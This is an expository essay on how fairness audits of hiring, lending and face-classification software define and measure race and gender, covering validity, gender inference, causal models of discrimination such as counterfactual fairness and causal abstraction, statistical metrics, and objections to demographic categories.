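**Content validity** is the extent to which a procedure measures everything that belongs to the concept and nothing else. Showing the recruiters only first names would leave out a women's college listed further down the page, and showing them photographs would add information the software never had.

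**Convergent validity** is agreement with measurements that researchers already trust. The auditor could compare the result with the gender that some applicants reported, or with the results of an experiment that sends out identical résumés under different names. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a new measure that exactly matched the old one would be unnecessary, so the auditor should expect some difference and be able to explain it.

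**Consequential validity** concerns what happens when people use the measurements. The company might keep the guesses and use them to address applicants. It might also hide names from the software and declare the problem solved, even though the women's college still lowers the score.

Jacobs and Wallach say that people should ideally report their own race and gender, and they call attempts to infer either one "fraught". That advice can conflict with measuring the aspect that matters. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply for a job, and because of names like Alex, recruiters mistake 50 of the women for men and 50 of the men for women. They call back 30% of the applicants they think are men and 20% of those they think are women, so the gap by perceived gender is 10 percentage points. By self-reported gender, 105 of the 500 women (21%) and 145 of the 500 men (29%) get a call, so the gap is 8 points.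 Using self-reports is more respectful of the applicants, but it understates the discrimination by a fifth.

Software complicates this because it doesn't perceive applicants the way a recruiter does. If its developers trained it on recruiters' past decisions, it may well penalize the cues that recruiters noticed. It may also penalize phrases that women use more often but that no recruiter would recognize as feminine. In that case, self-reported gender would be the better measure. A careful auditor would therefore want data on both perceived and self-reported gender.

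### What 60 papers did

Few fairness researchers took such care in the field's early years. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) examined 60 papers that dealt with fairness and mentioned race, all published between 2018 and 2020 at FAccT, the field's leading conference. Of these, 36 gave race some formal role, but 12 of the 36 left the groups abstract, so any category could replace race.

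The other 24 papers used 14 different sets of racial categories. The most common was Black and white, used in 11 papers. Three compared white with non-white people, two compared Black with non-Black people, and eight used more than two races. Two papers, both on computer vision, used skin colour. None used the exact categories of the US census. Only three of the 24 disclosed how they handled multiracial people. One labelled them "mixed", one put them under "other", and one dropped them.

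Only nine of the 24 papers gave any reason for their categories. Some had accepted whatever their data contained, and others needed two groups because their algorithm could not handle more. The researchers behind one of the papers that left race abstract had no sensitive attributes in their data, so they used the first two-valued column instead. Abdu and colleagues accept that different settings may call for different categories, but they want every paper to explain why its categories fit the setting.

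They worry most that unexplained choices let an organization pick categories that hide discrimination. For example, a lender might approve 60% of white applicants, 40% of Black applicants and 80% of Asian applicants. If its non-white applicants are half Black and half Asian, their combined approval rate is also 60%, so a comparison of white with non-white applicants shows parity.

The study is limited because one author did all the coding and the sample stops in 2020, when critiques like that of Hanna and colleagues had only just appeared.

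### Skin type in place of race

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), one of the computer-vision papers, became the reformers' best-known example. It tested whether three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female worked equally well on darker and lighter faces. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of two existing photograph collections, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had high shares of women and their populations lay towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour.

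"Gender Shades" classified faces by skin type instead of race, because people who share a racial label can differ widely in skin colour and racial categories change from one country to the next. Skin colour also affects how a face photographs, and cameras' default settings had long favoured lighter skin. A dermatologist assigned each face one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification, and the researchers grouped these into lighter (I to III) and darker (IV to VI). The scale is itself skewed towards lighter skin, since three of its six types can apply to people whom others see as white.

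The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The products tested are now long out of date. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the companies updated their systems after the results were published and substantially reduced the gaps.

Buolamwini and Gebru used two gender labels because the programs offered only two, and they acknowledged that this was reductive. The companies had not documented whether the labels meant gender identity or biological sex. Buolamwini and Gebru assigned each politician a gender from name, title and appearance, so their error rates mostly measure how often a program disagreed with human perception. The study could not show how the programs treated people whose gender others misperceive.

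Skin type may not have been the cause of the errors either. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) altered the skin tone in photographs, kept every other feature fixed, and found that the classifications barely changed. It concluded that the gap probably came from other features correlated with skin type. Skin type was still a good way to find the people the programs served badly, but a company that fixed only its handling of skin tone might have helped them very little.

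### Guessing gender

Auditors sometimes guess gender from names or photographs when their data has no gender column. Transgender advocates and critical scholars have long objected to this, while other fairness researchers depend on it. Dong and Wang (August 2026) argue that both camps are partly right because they are answering different questions. One question is about validity, or how well a guess measures a concept, and the other is about legitimacy, or whether the guess deserves any authority over the person.

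Dong and Wang call a prediction of gender illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, which includes having others recognize it. They conclude that every prediction does so to some degree. A wrong prediction misgenders someone by contradicting their gender identity. Even a correct one relies on the assumption that outsiders can read gender from a face or a name, when the person should have the final say. Predictions also reinforce norms about how women and men look or what they are named. People can challenge such norms in conversation, but a program keeps applying them until its developer changes it. Most programs also offer too few labels, leaving nonbinary people without one.

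Dong and Wang allow that predicting gender may sometimes be permissible. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that any infringement of a right needs a justification, but only an unjustified infringement violates the right. Similarly, a gender-prediction system could be illegitimate and still permissible for a narrow purpose that requires it.

They use a distinction from the writer Julia Serano to explain how an illegitimate guess can yield a valid measurement. Serano separates traditional sexism, which targets women and femininity, from oppositional sexism, which targets people who depart from gender norms, including transgender and nonbinary people. Much traditional sexism depends on appearances. For example, a man who harasses women in the street may harass a nonbinary person in the same way because he takes them for a woman. Perceived gender is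 the right variable for measuring this kind of sexism, even when the perception is wrong about the person's gender.

They illustrate the distinction between legitimate and valid sources with employment. Self-reported gender is legitimate for any comparison and valid for measuring the wage gap between women and men, but it is a poor guide to how recruiters treat candidates they have only seen online. Gender guessed from online photographs is illegitimate in both cases, but it can be valid for studying recruiters, though not wages. "Invalid" seems too strong a word for self-reported gender in the recruiter case, since it still revealed four-fifths of the gap in the résumé example.

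The method fails for most discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people. An auditor would need to know who is transgender or nonbinary, which depends on gender identity, and Dong and Wang hold that nobody can predict gender identity from outside. Suppose a company rejects all ten of its nonbinary applicants, and the auditor's program labels five of them women and five men. With 500 people under each label, the gap in rejection rates between women and men would hardly change. The audit would also misgender all ten, which is one of the harms it ought to detect.

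Dong and Wang claim that imputation cannot capture harm to transgender and nonbinary people. But they allow that some people are harmed because they visibly break gender norms, whatever their identity, and that a program that recognized the visible signs could measure part of that harm. Their claim is therefore more convincing for harms that depend on identity than for abuse provoked by appearance.

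They would permit imputation only when it brings a benefit against discrimination that no other reasonable method could achieve. Auditors should define the aspect of gender narrowly, avoid biometric data, and report only totals for groups. Three cases show how much the setting matters:

- **AI-generated images.** Researchers check whether a model draws doctors mostly as men. The pictures show no real people, so the program misgenders nobody, and perceived gender is the only kind the figures have.
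- **Films.** Researchers have used facial analysis to compare men's and women's screen time. The actors are real, and audiences also judge gender from voices and dialogue, which makes faces a weak measure. Identifying the actors and consulting their biographies would probably be more valid, though face recognition raises ethical problems of its own.
- **Names.** Nothing much reduces the illegitimacy of guessing a real person's gender from a name. The guess is more valid if it claims only to show how readers would perceive the written name.

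The conclusion that all prediction is illegitimate depends on defining legitimacy by self-determination, a definition that people who think sex is a biological fact will reject. Os Keyes, who rejects automatic gender recognition outright, would presumably find the exceptions too generous. A gender version of LinkedIn's system is a harder case because it would never assign anyone a single gender, so it is difficult to see whose self-determination it would restrict. Dong and Wang can reply that the system would still make guessing seem normal and entrench the usual labels. But that would be an effect on society at large, and they offer little evidence of its size.

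### Cost, small groups and lost comparisons

Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that checking validity can be time-consuming, and Wallach and colleagues add that researchers must check again whenever they use a measure in a new context. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) lists both validity and feasibility, which includes cost and the burden on evaluators, as criteria of good measurement. Wang notes that ease of implementation often determines whether anyone measures a disparity. If every audit of hiring software required a survey of recruiters, there would probably be fewer audits. A company that already has data on self-reported gender could use it and state whether the resulting estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

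Small groups are a problem of arithmetic. When an auditor compares approval rates p₀ and p₁ in groups of n₀ and n₁ people, the standard error of the gap (its typical random error) is

√[p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁]

For the lender that approved 60% of one group of 500 and 40% of another, the standard error of the gap is about 3 points, so the 20-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the second group had only 25 people, the standard error would be about 10 points, and the usual 95% range for the gap would be about 0 to 40 points. New York City's rules for auditing hiring software let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Among 1,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 19 people, no matter how badly the software treated them.

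This objection applies to dividing people into smaller groups, which reformers often want, but not to choosing a better aspect to measure. Replacing self-reported race with observed race leaves most groups about as large as before. Buolamwini and Gebru also avoided small groups by choosing their subjects. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of their photographs, compared with 4% of one older collection. A lender can't choose its applicants this way. Where groups are too small, Wang suggests adding qualitative evidence, such as interviews.

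The loss of comparability is harder to avoid. Abdu and colleagues found 14 sets of categories, which already make results difficult to compare, and the problem could get worse if each auditor chose a different aspect of race. Hanna and colleagues advise collecting several measures, so auditors could keep the standard question to follow trends and add a second measure suited to the decision. This works only for new data, because auditors can't go back and ask how a loan officer saw an applicant in 1995.

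A second measure also gives an organization another chance to pick the answer it prefers. Auditors could reduce that risk by publishing their categories, and why they chose them, before they look at the results. The lender that approved 40% of its Black applicants could not switch to comparing white with non-white people after seeing the figures.

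## The argument that race and sex cannot be separated from their effects

An auditor who compares men and women with similar qualifications assumes that gender and qualifications are separate, so one can vary while the other stays fixed. The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann deny this. They argue that much of what researchers list as the effects of race or sex is part of what race and sex are. They mainly criticize a family of fairness metrics that define discrimination as worse treatment caused by a person's group membership. If the argument is right, it also casts doubt on the best-known experiments on racial discrimination in hiring.

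### Cause and effect in the Berkeley admissions

The standard example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) recount in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap vanished when researchers compared men and women who had applied to the same department. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place, such as those in the humanities and social sciences.

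A simplified version with two departments and invented figures gives the same totals:

| | Mathematics | History | Overall admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of men applying | 80% | 20% | 44% |
| Share of women applying | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| Admission rate, men and women alike | 50% | 20% | |

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop modern causal models, argues that nobody can interpret such figures without a theory of how they came about. A structural causal model states the theory as a set of equations. Each variable has one equation, which calculates its value from its direct causes and some random noise. Here the group variable A is the applicant's sex, D is the department and Ŷ is the admission decision:

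D = f(A, noise)

Ŷ = g(A, D, noise)

Pearl draws the same theory as a diagram with arrows from sex to department, from department to admission, and from sex straight to admission.

The do-operator describes what would happen if someone set a variable directly. The operation do(D = mathematics) replaces the equation for D with the value "mathematics" for everyone and leaves the other equations unchanged. This differs from looking at the people who chose mathematics, since they may be better prepared for it than the rest.

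The operator lets Pearl separate two routes by which sex could affect admission. The direct effect is how much women's admission rate would change if they applied to the departments they actually chose but their forms listed them as men. The departments in the table would still admit 35% of them, so the direct effect is zero. It would also be zero if everyone had to apply to mathematics and only the sex on the forms changed, because mathematics admits 50% either way. The indirect effect is how much the rate would change if the forms stayed the same but women chose departments in the same proportions as men. It would rise to 44%, an increase of 9 percentage points. Pearl treats the direct effect as the measure of intentional discrimination, and by that measure these departments did not discriminate.

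Both calculations rely on modularity, the assumption that each equation describes a separate mechanism that could be changed without disturbing the others. When the imaginary women move to mathematics, the equation for admission and the meaning of "sex" must both stay the same.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, built a fairness metric on models of this kind and tried it on predictions of success at law school. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols:

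P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

X is the data recorded about the person, and U stands for background factors, such as aptitude, that nothing in the model causes. The subscript A←a′ means that the do-operator has set the group to a′. To check the condition, a researcher infers the probable values of U for this person, changes the group, and then recalculates everything that depends on the group.

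The recalculation can include the choice of department. A woman whom the history department rejected might have applied to mathematics and got in if she had been a man. The admissions process in the table could therefore fail counterfactual fairness even though the direct effect of sex is zero. Carey and Wu, however, describe the metric as changing the person's group while all other attributes stay equal. If this is read literally, she still applies to history, and the process passes. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues more generally that someone has to choose which imaginary worlds to consider and how closely the person in them must resemble the real one. Researchers still treat the metric as a standard option, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a recent survey, presents it alongside the statistical metrics.

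### Why there may be no "sex on its own"

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the trouble starts earlier, when the researcher gives sex and department choice separate places in the diagram. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A causal diagram assumes modularity, so it must be possible to change the link between sex and department choice while sex itself stays the same thing.
2. The sex that matters for discrimination is a social status. Men's greater tendency to apply to mathematics, and the belief that mathematical careers suit men, are part of what makes up that status.
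3. Changing those patterns would therefore change what sex is. It would not simply switch off one of its effects.
4. So there is no "sex on its own" whose direct effect a researcher could isolate.

The second premise is that these patterns constitute sex as a status and do not merely result from it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the difference with religion, where most people accept that social practice makes the category what it is. Suppose a diagram shows being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass, believing in the resurrection and accepting the Pope's infallibility, and a researcher wants the direct effect of being Catholic on some outcome, apart from these. By modularity, the researcher could replace Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue for every Catholic in the world, and the category "Catholic" would keep its meaning and its other effects. This seems absurd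 because, although Hu and Kohler-Hausmann admit that an individual Catholic can skip Mass or reject papal infallibility, the religion could not lose all its practices and remain the same religion. They call the Pope "a Catholic-y thing", and mathematics is similarly a male thing in our society.

Pearl had answered earlier critics of modularity that an intervention only has to be imaginable, not physically possible. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that practicality is not the issue. If a chemist removes a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, what remains is no longer water, so studying it will not reveal how water behaves.

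Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support the second premise with an example about earlobes. Suppose an admissions officer rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but few people would put it in the same class as rejecting women. Now suppose a whole society steers people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. Rejecting them would then look much more like sex discrimination. They conclude that the groups we worry about must consist in more than a shared bodily trait.

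The example shows that social patterns help explain why discrimination is a serious wrong, but it is weaker evidence that those patterns are part of the category. US law forbids employers to discriminate based on genetic information, largely out of concern about what they might do with it, yet a gene variant is the same whatever employers do. Someone with a thin view of race, or a biological view of sex, can likewise say that the trait is separate from how society treats it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave a full defence of their thicker view to other work, so a reader who rejects that view has little reason to accept the second premise.

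The third premise also depends on how large a change we imagine. One more woman applying to mathematics does not alter what it is to be a woman. The size of the change affects even the arithmetic of the Berkeley example. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, so that mathematics has 1,300 applicants for 650 places and history has 700 for 140. A single woman who chose departments as men do would have a 44% chance of admission. If all the women did so, mathematics would have 1,600 applicants for the same 650 places, and the overall admission rate for both sexes would be 39.5%. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument is about meanings rather than places, but it too is far more convincing for changes to a whole society than for changes to one application.

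### Perceptions, parts and signals

That distinction matters for audit studies, which change one application at a time. In the most famous, from 2004, economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictional résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, and better qualifications raised callbacks more for the white-sounding names. The experimenters changed only the name, and most readers took the result to show an effect of race. But if names and education are part of race, it is not obvious what "an effect of race" means.

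Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, avoid the question by studying the perception of race instead of race itself. An experimenter cannot change an applicant's race, but can change what an employer believes about it. The cause also has a definite starting time, which is when the employer first perceives the applicant's race. This approach fits the résumé study well, but perceived race cannot replace race everywhere in a model. For example, this employer's perception did not cause any earlier discrimination that kept the applicant out of a good school.

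Sen and Wasow (2016) divide race into parts in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’ featured on Vox*, quotes a summary that lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status among these parts. Researchers can expose decision-makers to a racial cue, such as a name, or study how one part varies within a single racial group. For example, they could study whether courts give longer sentences to darker-skinned Black defendants than to lighter-skinned ones.

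Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects that the bundle does not explain why the experimenters changed the names as they did. Changing Greg to Neil also changes the applicant's name, but we would learn nothing about race from it. Bertrand and Mullainathan needed names that signaled race to employers, so they surveyed people about which race they associated with each name and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American but which respondents did not recognize as such.

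Weinberger therefore treats the name as a signal of the category. The experimenter leaves the category alone and sets the signal to the value it would normally have if the category were different, to see how this affects the outcome. Weinberger compares this with testing whether buyers pay more for authentic paintings. A dealer can't turn a forgery into an original, but could list an original as a forgery and see how the offers change. The value people place on authenticity is a social fact, but being authentic is still different from being labelled authentic. Likewise, race could depend entirely on social practice and still be different from the names and faces people use to detect it.

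Some studies test the effect of race as a signal without changing anyone's apparent race. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the racial make-up of drivers police stopped by day with that of drivers stopped at night, when officers can rarely see who is driving. A larger racial disparity by day would suggest that officers were using race to decide whom to stop.

Weinberger admits that the method has limits. Academics restaged the first 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump with a man copying Clinton's words and gestures and a woman copying Trump's. Many people in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the original, partly because he smiled so much. People judge a smile differently on a man, so this reaction does not show that Clinton faced no sexism. A fairer test would also have changed the smile, and then perhaps the voice and the clothes, but it is hard to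 know where to stop. If the list of signals to change is open-ended, asking how Clinton would have fared as a man becomes much the same as asking how male politicians fare in general. Weinberger concedes that the causal question then has no clear meaning.

Hiring software can fall anywhere between these cases. An auditor can change the name on a résumé and run the program again, which is better controlled than any experiment on people. But if the program has learned to penalize phrases that women use more often, the auditor faces the same open-ended list.

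Weinberger thinks abandoning causation altogether would have a serious drawback. In most hiring, an employer may lawfully reject someone simply out of dislike, so a law against racial discrimination has to distinguish that from rejection because of race.

### Race as an abstraction

These replies all avoid putting race and its parts into the same causal diagram, but Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, doubt that they answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann on their own terms. If race is made up of many social features, then so is the perception of race, and the same problem arises there. Weinberger's method works only if names, universities and social position are all signals of race rather than parts of it, which comes close to adopting the thin view. Mossé and colleagues accept the thick view and change the model instead.

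The argument starts with the example of a bird that has learned to peck at red objects. When it pecks at a crimson one, we can say it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red. Both statements are true, at different levels of detail. The detailed model contains shades such as crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, while the coarse model contains only red and blue. A mapping called an alignment connects the two models by sending crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

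A mapping that simplifies a model counts as a causal abstraction only if it is causally consistent. This means that changing something in the detailed model and then mapping the result to the coarse one must give the same answer as mapping first and then making the matching change in the coarse model.

Suppose the bird pecks at 90% of crimson objects and 90% of scarlet ones, and never at cyan or turquoise. Changing an object from crimson to cyan lowers the rate by 90 points, and so does changing it from scarlet to turquoise. It therefore makes sense to speak of the effect of changing red to blue. If the bird pecked at only 10% of scarlet objects, changing red to blue might lower the rate by 90 points or by 10, depending on the shade of red. The coarse model would then be a poor abstraction of the detailed one.

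Nobody can change an object from red to blue and keep it crimson, so colour and shade violate modularity. This is harmless unless the researcher puts both in one diagram with an arrow from red to crimson. Modularity has to hold within each model, and the mapping between the models records which variables make up which others.

Mossé and colleagues treat race in the same way. The detailed model contains a person's appearance, ancestry, name, education, work history and so on, and a theory of what race is supplies the mapping from these to a race. An audit study uses a different mapping, which keeps only what appears on the résumé. Each résumé could belong to many people, and for simplicity Mossé and colleagues assign it the race most common among them. If both mappings are causally consistent, then

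P(callback | do(race 1)) − P(callback | do(race 2)) = P(callback | do(résumé 1)) − P(callback | do(résumé 2))

The experimenters want to know the effect of race, which is the left-hand side, and they can measure the right-hand side by changing the name. Changing Greg to Jamal can count as changing race even if names are part of what race is, much as changing crimson to cyan counts as changing red to blue.

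Mossé and colleagues also use the model to address Kohler-Hausmann's worry that an experimenter who flooded a city with résumés from applicants called Jamal might change what employers there associate with the name. They reply that the mapping itself may depend on how common a name is. Researchers can safely ignore this in a small experiment, but policymakers may not be able to when they make a sweeping change.

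### What the mapping leaves open

The equation for the résumé study holds only if different ways of changing race have roughly the same effect, and they may not. Suppose that among applicants who went to Harvard, employers call back 12% of those named Greg and 8% of those named Jamal, so Greg's rate is 50% higher, as in the study. Replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, would also change the race that an employer is likely to infer. If that change alone lowered Greg's rate to 11%, and changing both the name and the university lowered it to 6%, the effect of race could be 1 point, 4 points or 6. Mossé and colleagues say that the choice of how to combine these numbers depends partly on what we think makes discrimination wrong.

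They leave open whether any plausible mapping for race stays even approximately consistent across settings. *Causal Agnosticism About Race* is more skeptical. It argues that race often violates the conditions researchers need to infer causation, and recommends withholding judgment on whether race is a cause.

The auditor also has to decide whom to compare. Suppose a man and a woman with identical credentials attend job interviews, both wearing skirts. On one view this is a perfect test because only gender differs. On another it is a bad test because clothing is part of gender, and the man is breaking a norm that the woman is following. Mossé and colleagues point out that an auditor can accept that clothing is part of gender and still hold it fixed on purpose. The study then compares women who conform to gender norms with men who do not, which may be the comparison the auditor wants.

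The US Supreme Court faced a similar choice in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), where an employer had fired a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both comparisons change the man's sex, but the majority held "attracted to men" fixed, while the dissenters held "attracted to the same sex" fixed. A causal model can represent either comparison.

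The Berkeley case works the same way. If an auditor treats department choice as part of sex and lets it vary, women's admission rate changes by 9 points. A second auditor could agree about what sex is but hold department fixed, because they think men and women who apply to the same department deserve the same chance. The effect is then zero.

Mossé and colleagues' account also accommodates the question Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would rather ask: how would the meaning of a group change if its parts were different? If a child is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones*, we can ask whether her parents would have let her watch it if she were an adult, or if childhood came with different rules. For race, the second question is whether a person would have been treated better if race itself had meant something else. In the abstraction model, the researcher answers it by changing the mapping. It is still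 a causal question, though no experiment with résumés could answer it.

### What a prosecutor perceives

In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, published before the abstraction model appeared, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann examine what happens in a decision-maker's mind. Researchers often study whether prosecutors treat Black and white people differently when their files are otherwise the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that files with the same entries need not mean the same thing to the prosecutor, because perceiving someone's race brings with it beliefs and associations that affect how the prosecutor reads everything else. In one experiment they cite, people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black.

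If police arrest Black people more readily than white people, a clean, arrest-free record is more surprising for a Black person and may also be better evidence of good conduct. Suppose that 60% of law-abiding people and 10% of offenders have clean records in a heavily policed group, compared with 95% and 50% in a lightly policed group. A clean record then multiplies the odds that someone is law-abiding by 6 in the first group but by only 1.9 in the second. A prosecutor who knows about the difference in policing can therefore weigh the two records accurately only by treating them differently according to race.

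Holding more things equal doesn't remove the difficulty. A researcher might add that police arrested both people in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The location now matches, but a prosecutor may find the Black person's presence there unremarkable and the white person's odd. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that by choosing what to hold equal, researchers choose what two people must have in common to deserve the same treatment. That is a moral judgment, and in their view researchers usually present it as a technical one.

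Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this argument to a study by Johann Gaebler and colleagues, who found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white people at similar rates when the alleged offences, prior arrests and other details matched. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that race had limited effects on charging, but noted that their method did not capture discrimination at earlier stages, such as arrest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that earlier discrimination cannot be set aside so easily, because it shapes what prosecutors associate with race. Whether equal charging rates are fair then depends on how prosecutors should interpret a record that biased policing helped produce.

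Even so, they say explicitly that they do not dispute the moral conclusions people have drawn from much of the research using audit studies. They think those conclusions depend on the premise that employers should treat Greg and Jamal alike when their résumés match, and they think researchers should state and defend that premise. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had earlier called discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an act and condemns it.

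In *Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena*, an early workshop draft, Hu (2026) extends the argument to attempts to detect discrimination with value-free causal methods. A researcher might define the direct effect of race as whatever remains after holding everything else fixed. But the researcher can always find another step between race and the outcome, such as an employer's hostility to Black applicants. Holding that hostility fixed would make the effect vanish, even though the employer is plainly racist. To avoid this, the researcher must specify which steps belong to the effect of race, and Hu argues that doing so always involves moral judgments. For example, if a firm hires through its employees' friends, and friendships are racially segregated, the researcher cannot determine from the data alone whether to count the friendships as part of how race affects hiring.

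### How much of the argument survives

Mossé and colleagues' model refutes the claim that a causal model must treat race or sex as an inherent trait. It starts from a thick view of race and still gives the effect of race a definite meaning, provided that the mapping is consistent enough. Calling a category constructed is therefore not enough to discredit an audit study or a causal metric. A critic has to show that the parts of the category have very different effects in the case at hand, and researchers can check whether they do.

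The criticism of Pearl's reading of Berkeley is stronger. The zero direct effect in the simplified table is correct, and it shows that the departments ignored the sex stated on the application form. But whether the university treated women fairly also depends on whether it had good reason to offer fewer places per applicant in the subjects that women tended to choose. Pearl's calculation does not address that question because it holds department fixed.

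Hu's dilemma is strongest against researchers who claim that their causal findings involve no moral judgment. It has less force against those who state their judgments. Weinberger, for example, says that treating qualifications as a legitimate basis for hiring is a moral assumption, and Mossé and colleagues do not claim to have justified the assumptions behind the résumé study. Hu and these researchers agree that someone has to choose the comparison on moral grounds. They disagree mainly about whether causal methods are still the best place to start. Hu worries that starting there gives statisticians too much influence over what counts as discrimination.

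### Why statistical metrics escape the objection

Demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity contain no do-operator. They are calculated by sorting real people by the group variable and counting what happened to them, with no need to estimate what would have happened if they had belonged to another group. The modularity objection therefore does not apply to these metrics. For example, the 9-point gap among applicants at Berkeley exists whether department choice is an effect of sex, a part of it or neither.

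This reply would be less useful if the two kinds of metric were the same, as *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) claimed. Silva (2024), who helped to devise counterfactual fairness, rejects that claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. The paper shows that for any predictor that satisfies demographic parity but ignores causal assumptions, there is a possible world that fits all the data but in which the predictor is not counterfactually fair.

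Suppose that half of each group has a hidden trait. In one world, a lender approves everyone who has it. In another, it approves members of group 0 who have the trait and members of group 1 who lack it. The approval rate is 50% for both groups in both worlds, so demographic parity holds and the lender's records look identical. But in the second world, every applicant would have received the opposite decision as a member of the other group. Demographic parity cannot detect this because it only compares approval rates between groups.

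Statistical metrics still need an account of the group, because someone has to choose how to label people, as the example of perceived and self-reported gender showed, and which people to compare. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note that researchers make the same mistake in ordinary statistics whenever they "adjust for" features that go along with race or sex. An auditor who compares all applicants to Berkeley reports a gap of 9 points, and one who compares applicants within each department reports almost none. Each has taken a view on whether women's choice of department should count against the university, even though neither needs a causal model to do the arithmetic.

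## The case for refusing or replacing the categories

An auditor who compares men and women at Berkeley must first sort the applicants by gender, with or without a causal model. Some critics, including a transgender computing researcher, conservative American judges and French trade unions, object to this sorting for very different reasons. Others would keep auditing but group people by something other than race or gender. Many in both camps also believe that counting people by category makes the category more rigid, a claim researchers can partly test.

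### Keyes on automatic gender recognition

Automatic gender recognition is software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph or video. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) reviewed 58 papers on it from seven leading journals and conferences. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as binary, 72.4% as unchangeable, and 60.3% as a matter of visible bodily features. Developers had suggested using the software to alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender entered a bathroom. Others imagined billboards that would advertise cars to men and dresses to women.

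If software misjudges someone's gender at a bathroom door, the result could be a confrontation or a call to the police. Some developers have added trans people's faces to their training data, which may reduce these errors. But Keyes's main argument applies even to accurate software. Trans people have a gender other than the one society assigned them, so Keyes argues that their lives show self-knowledge comes first in defining gender. In Keyes's view, assigning a gender from outside, without consent, contradicts this, which makes trans-inclusive software "a contradiction in terms".

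This argument takes gender to mean gender identity. An auditor who wants to know how recruiters perceive applicants is measuring perceived gender, which is why Dong and Wang accept some guesses as valid measurements. Keyes also still allows much counting by gender. Keyes advises researchers to let people describe their own gender, and designers to ask whether they need gender at all, since a company selling cars could look for people interested in cars. A company that followed this advice could still audit its decisions by self-reported gender, but it would have no label for anyone who declined to answer.

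### Colour-blindness in American law

Colour-blind liberals believe that the state should treat citizens as individuals and take no notice of their race. Their view gained legal support in 2023, when the US Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The majority objected to racial preferences in general, but it also criticized the racial categories. Bernstein (2023), in *Students for Fair Admissions and the End of Racial Classification*, considers this criticism the most important new element of the ruling. Bernstein, a law professor, had filed a brief for the winning side that made the same criticism.

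Chief Justice John Roberts called the categories "imprecise in many ways". He objected that "Asian" combined South Asians with East Asians, so a university could admit few of one and make up for it with the other. He called "Hispanic" arbitrary or undefined. He also said the universities would apparently prefer a class with 15% of its students from Mexico to one with 10% from several Latin American countries, although they said they wanted diversity. When a justice asked which box applicants from the Middle East should tick, North Carolina's lawyer did not know, although the application form listed the Middle East under "White". Justice Samuel Alito, also questioning the categories, assumed Afghans counted as Asian, but federal policy counts them as white.

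Justice Neil Gorsuch went further in a separate opinion, noting that officials had drawn up the categories in the 1970s without consulting anthropologists or sociologists, and had warned against using them to determine eligibility for federal programs. He also described disputes over who counts as Hispanic. One decision denied the status to a person of Italian Argentine descent, while another granted it to a person of Sephardic Jewish ancestry.

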